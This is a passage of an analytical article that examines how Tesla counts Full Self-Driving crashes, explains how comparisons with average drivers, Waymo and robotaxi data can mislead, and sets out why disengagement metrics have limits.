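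In May 2026 a Reuters (2026) investigation found that this comparison greatly exaggerates FSD's advantage, because many crashes that need a tow truck don't set off an airbag. If a car runs into the back of another at moderate speed and can't drive away, but no airbag deploys, both cars count towards the US average. If one of them had been a Tesla on FSD, Tesla would not have counted the crash as a major collision.

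The federal data also show in which crashes airbags deployed. For Reuters, Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan used those crashes to recalculate an earlier claim that Teslas on FSD or Autopilot went ten times as far between crashes. He got about three times as far. He added that this doesn't mean FSD is three times safer than the average driver, because the comparison has other flaws.

One of them is the age of the cars. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8, and many older cars lack automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring. Tesla's own 2025 counts give an idea of how much of the advantage has nothing to do with FSD:

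| FSD compared with | Distance between major collisions |
|---|---|
| Average US vehicle, by Tesla's method | 7.6 times as far |
| Hand-driven Teslas with active safety | 2.5 times as far |
| The same Teslas, on FSD's mix of roads | 2.0 times as far |

By Tesla's method, manually driven Teslas travel three times as far between major collisions as the average vehicle. That factor reflects the mismatch between counting Tesla's crashes by airbag deployment and other crashes by whether a vehicle was towed, the newer age of Tesla's cars, and any differences between Tesla owners and other drivers.

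Tesla defends its choice of data by saying that the main alternative, a sample of police-reported crashes, consists mostly of crashes that only damaged property, and that a third database covers only deaths. It also points out that many crashes go unreported to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. These are fair reasons to reject the other two databases, but they don't explain why Tesla didn't use the airbag crashes in the one it chose. Tesla did not answer Reuters's detailed questions. On its method page, it describes the comparison among Teslas as the most direct one and says the US average only reinforces it.

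### Five seconds or thirty

Tesla's five-second window is shorter than the SGO's 30 seconds. If FSD steers towards a closed lane and the driver takes over but hits a barrier eight seconds later, the crash is reportable under the SGO. Tesla counts it as a manual crash, which lowers FSD's crash rate and raises the comparison group's.

A 30-second window has the opposite problem, because it can include crashes that have nothing to do with the software. At 50 km/h a car travels more than 400 metres in that time, and a driver who switched FSD off to park might then hit a post. Tesla could largely resolve this by publishing its rates with both windows.

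In June 2026 two US senators asked NHTSA whether it had checked Tesla's claims. In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they also pointed out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla. This would affect hand-driven Teslas too, so it matters less when Teslas are compared with each other than when they are compared with the US average. NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data* (2026).

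### What the Dutch regulator relied on

Tesla also used the disputed figures in Europe. In November 2024 it sent RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, a link to its safety report, as Kirkham and Mannes found in *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*. RDW approved FSD for Dutch roads in April 2026. Soon afterwards a Tesla manager claimed, in slides sent to Swedish regulators, that cars on FSD go seven times as far between crashes and that the system could have saved 32,000 lives. The 32,000 figure assumes that Teslas on FSD replace every vehicle in the United States, including lorries and motorcycles.

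RDW told Kirkham and Mannes that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics". RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* lists more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with FSD in Europe, which it compared with data from the newest Teslas without FSD. RDW says it checked how Tesla collected and analysed the data.

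The American counts may have played some part. Tesla says it spent several months auditing its collision data with RDW, and the data set includes North America. The two accounts are compatible, because an audit can confirm that the counts are right without anyone basing a decision on them.

The European test driving was too short to establish a crash rate. According to figures Tesla published later, manually driven Teslas in Europe have about 0.48 collisions per million kilometres. At that rate, one would expect only about one collision in the 1.8 million kilometres of test driving. RDW must therefore have relied mainly on how the car and its driver monitoring behaved in tests.

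RDW's conclusion was also narrower than Tesla's slogan. In its first explanation, RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems because it monitors the driver strictly. After a debate in the Dutch parliament in June, RDW wrote "at least as safe". Neither statement compares FSD with a person driving unaided. RDW also warned in the first explanation that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable, so American crash rates, however good, would not settle how safe the European version is.

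### Crashes on European roads

By mid-June nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres on FSD "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. Tesla then published results from customers' driving in five countries between April and August. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) gives 12 collisions in 102.1 million kilometres with FSD and 627 in 1,295.7 million kilometres of manual driving, a rate 4.1 times as high.

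Here too, more of the FSD driving was on highways. On the same mix of roads, the hand-driven cars would have had about 40 collisions, which reduces the factor to 3.4. Because there were only 12 FSD collisions, the 95% interval is wide, from about 1.9 to 6.5. This is fairly good evidence that drivers using FSD crashed less often in those months, although they chose when to use it and the period didn't include a winter. At the same rate, RDW's 24 million kilometres would include about three collisions. Either the Dutch cars had fewer by chance, or RDW doesn't consider every collision "relevant".

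Outsiders can't check the full case because Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed (Popa, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, 2026). The summer's results also came from cars that could exceed speed limits by up to 50%, a margin that RDW approved cutting to 10% in November (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). Nearly a dozen countries have followed the Dutch approval with their own (Faisal, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, 2026), but the European Commission wants further safety changes before it approves the system for the whole EU (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

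### Whose crash rate is it?

Even with perfect counts, a supervised system's crash rate would measure the software and its drivers together. Tesla tells regulators that the driver's ability to take over contributes to the low collision rates, and that judging the system only by how it drives would mischaracterise it.

A simple model shows the consequences. Let *m* be the number of mistakes per million miles that would cause a major collision if nobody stepped in, and *c* the share of them that drivers catch. Ignoring crashes with other causes, the collision rate is

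*r* = *m*(1 − *c*)

Here are two stacks with invented numbers:

| Invented example | Stack A | Stack B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mistakes per million miles, *m* | 10 | 4 |
| Share that drivers catch, *c* | 98% | 90% |
| Collisions per million miles, *r* | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A has half B's collision rate, but only because its drivers are better at catching mistakes. Without drivers, A would crash two and a half times as often as B. A buyer who plans to supervise attentively might reasonably use *r*, but judging which stack is ready to drive alone requires *m*.

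Nobody can calculate *m* from *r* without knowing *c*. FSD's actual rate of 0.2 would be consistent with 0.4 dangerous mistakes per million miles if drivers caught half of them, or 20 if they caught 99%. Former Tesla employees told Reuters they had seen clips in which FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks and drivers took over at the last second. Those near misses are part of *m* but don't appear in the crash rate.

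Better software could also make *c* worse, because people may stop watching a system that rarely fails. If A's developers halved its mistakes to 5 but its drivers then caught only 95% of them, its collision rate would rise from 0.2 to 0.25. The evidence on attention is mixed. Tesla's cabin monitoring detected a third as many signs of fatigue per mile on highways with FSD as without it, but people have filmed dozens of Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel, as Popa reports. We can't calculate *c* from either fact.

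The mix of roads can reverse a ranking too, again with invented numbers:

| Invented example | Stack C | Stack D |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per million freeway miles | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Collisions per million city miles | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Share of miles on freeways | 90% | 50% |
| Collisions per million miles overall | 0.14 | 0.24 |

D is 20% better on both kinds of road, but its overall rate is 71% higher because it does more of the difficult driving. Separating the roads, as Tesla does, removes this effect but not a similar one within each kind of road. Researchers told Reuters that drivers often avoid using driver assistance in complicated traffic. The hardest city miles may therefore end up in the hand-driven group.

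### Beside Waymo

Tesla and Waymo both count crashes in which airbags deploy, so their figures look comparable. Tesla's FSD had 240 major collisions in 706 million miles off highways, or 0.34 per million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had 80 crashes with an airbag deployment in 271.3 million miles, also excluding freeways, or 0.29 per million. The 95% interval for the ratio of Tesla's rate to Waymo's runs from about 0.9 to 1.5, so chance could explain the difference.

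The definitions favour Tesla. Waymo counts a crash if an airbag deploys in any vehicle involved, while Tesla counts one only if a restraint deploys in its own car. Tesla's cars also had human drivers to catch mistakes. On the other hand, Waymo's cars drive in a few cities and Tesla's drive all over North America, and human crash rates differ severalfold from place to place. Tesla's miles may well include many icy roads that Waymo's cars have never driven on.

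These two rates don't establish which software is safer, and nobody can correct them properly without knowing where the Teslas drove and how often their drivers prevented a crash. Tesla's crash rate also doesn't support the claim that FSD could replace Waymo's Driver now and do as well. Tesla would need a good record with nobody supervising to support that claim.

### Tesla's robotaxis

The robotaxis should eventually provide such a record, but people also supervised the early service. Reuters reported that when it began in Austin in June 2025, a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat and others watched remotely, and that both could take control. Tesla had also filmed the area for months and trained the software on particular streets, so a low crash rate there would not have shown how well the same software drives elsewhere.

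Fortune (2026) counted 14 robotaxi crashes up to mid-January 2026 over an estimated 800,000 miles, or 17.5 per million miles (95% interval 9.6 to 29.4). It compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for the average driver, which would make the robotaxis' crash rate four times as high. But the SGO covers many bumps too gentle to change a car's speed by 8 km/h, so this comparison is unfair to Tesla, much as Tesla's own comparison is unfair to other cars.

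Waymo's SGO reports are a better match. They came to 7.4 per million driverless miles before the IIHS researchers removed the minor incidents. That rate is below the bottom of Tesla's interval, even though Waymo's reports came from a period when companies had to report any contact and Tesla's robotaxis had safety monitors. The early Tesla service therefore probably had more incidents per mile. But the mileage is only an estimate, and the comparison is between Tesla's first months in one city and Waymo's years of driving in four. It also includes crashes that other drivers caused.

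Where Tesla has redacted the narratives, researchers also can't pick out the serious crashes by reading them, as Teoh and colleagues did for Waymo.

No reliable crash rate can be calculated for late 2026, because the SGO doesn't require companies to report mileage and the January figures are out of date. In May Tesla had about 50 robotaxis in Austin, some still with monitors, while by the autumn NHTSA estimated about 1,000 across the whole service. A useful calculation would need separate mileage for cars with and without a monitor.

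As with Zoox, the unknown mileage can make the crash rate more uncertain than chance does. With 30 reported crashes (an invented number), the 95% interval would be 6.7 to 14.3 crashes per million miles if the robotaxis had driven 3 million miles, but 2.0 to 4.3 if they had driven 10 million.

Motorhead reports that in the latest SGO data, Tesla's robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles, and that remote operators intervened five times. The newsletter is useful mainly for pointing to NHTSA's records, where anyone can check the crashes but not the miles. If the remote operators steered or braked, the software wasn't driving alone, even if the driver's seat was empty. That would matter for the comparison with Waymo, which says it has never used remote driving.

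### Miles per disengagement

Since crashes are rare, people often compare stacks by how far each one drives before a human has to take over. For years California required companies that tested automated vehicles on its public roads to report every disengagement, meaning that the automation failed and switched off, or that the test driver had to take over for safety.

The rule covered test driving under a state permit, at Level 3 and above. It didn't cover owners using FSD, which is Level 2, or trips in a commercial driverless service. A driverless car has no test driver to take over, so the nearest equivalent for Waymo is how often its cars request remote help, and Waymo doesn't publish that.

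Tesla owners have tried to supply the missing data by recording their own drives on volunteer websites such as the FSD Community Tracker. They decide which takeovers to enter and which to call critical. One owner may take over whenever the car hesitates, while another may wait until it is about to hit the kerb. The owners who record their drives may also differ from those who don't.

Tesla's route tests in six European cities show how little such a number means by itself. Tesla counted a test as failed if the safety driver intervened, and its table lists 2,267 failures, 846 of them at traffic lights. If every run covered the whole route, the cars drove about 22,900 kilometres and failed a test about every 10 kilometres. One takeover could count as several failures, such as when a traffic light and a crosswalk were at the same junction, but the traffic-light failures alone would still mean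 a takeover about every 27 kilometres.

Tesla classed none of these failures as safety-critical, and it reports no collisions caused by FSD in more than 793,000 miles of test driving in Europe. A system can therefore need frequent interventions and still cause no collisions when trained drivers supervise it. Tesla also chose the routes for their difficulty. A company that tested the same software on quiet suburban roads could report a figure many times better.

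Ranking companies by this measure would also reward riskier testing. A test driver who waits longer before taking over will record fewer disengagements but take more risks. A company that tells its drivers to be cautious will look worse than one that doesn't, even if both use identical software.

The measure is more useful inside one company, where the routes, drivers and rules can stay the same while the software changes. Tesla displays miles between interventions on large screens in its Utah office. A former employee told Reuters that the number "would go up and down like the stock market", without consistent improvement, but Tesla told European regulators that its disengagement rates had fallen. The two statements may refer to different periods or groups of drivers, and without the numbers, outsiders can't tell which better describes the current software.
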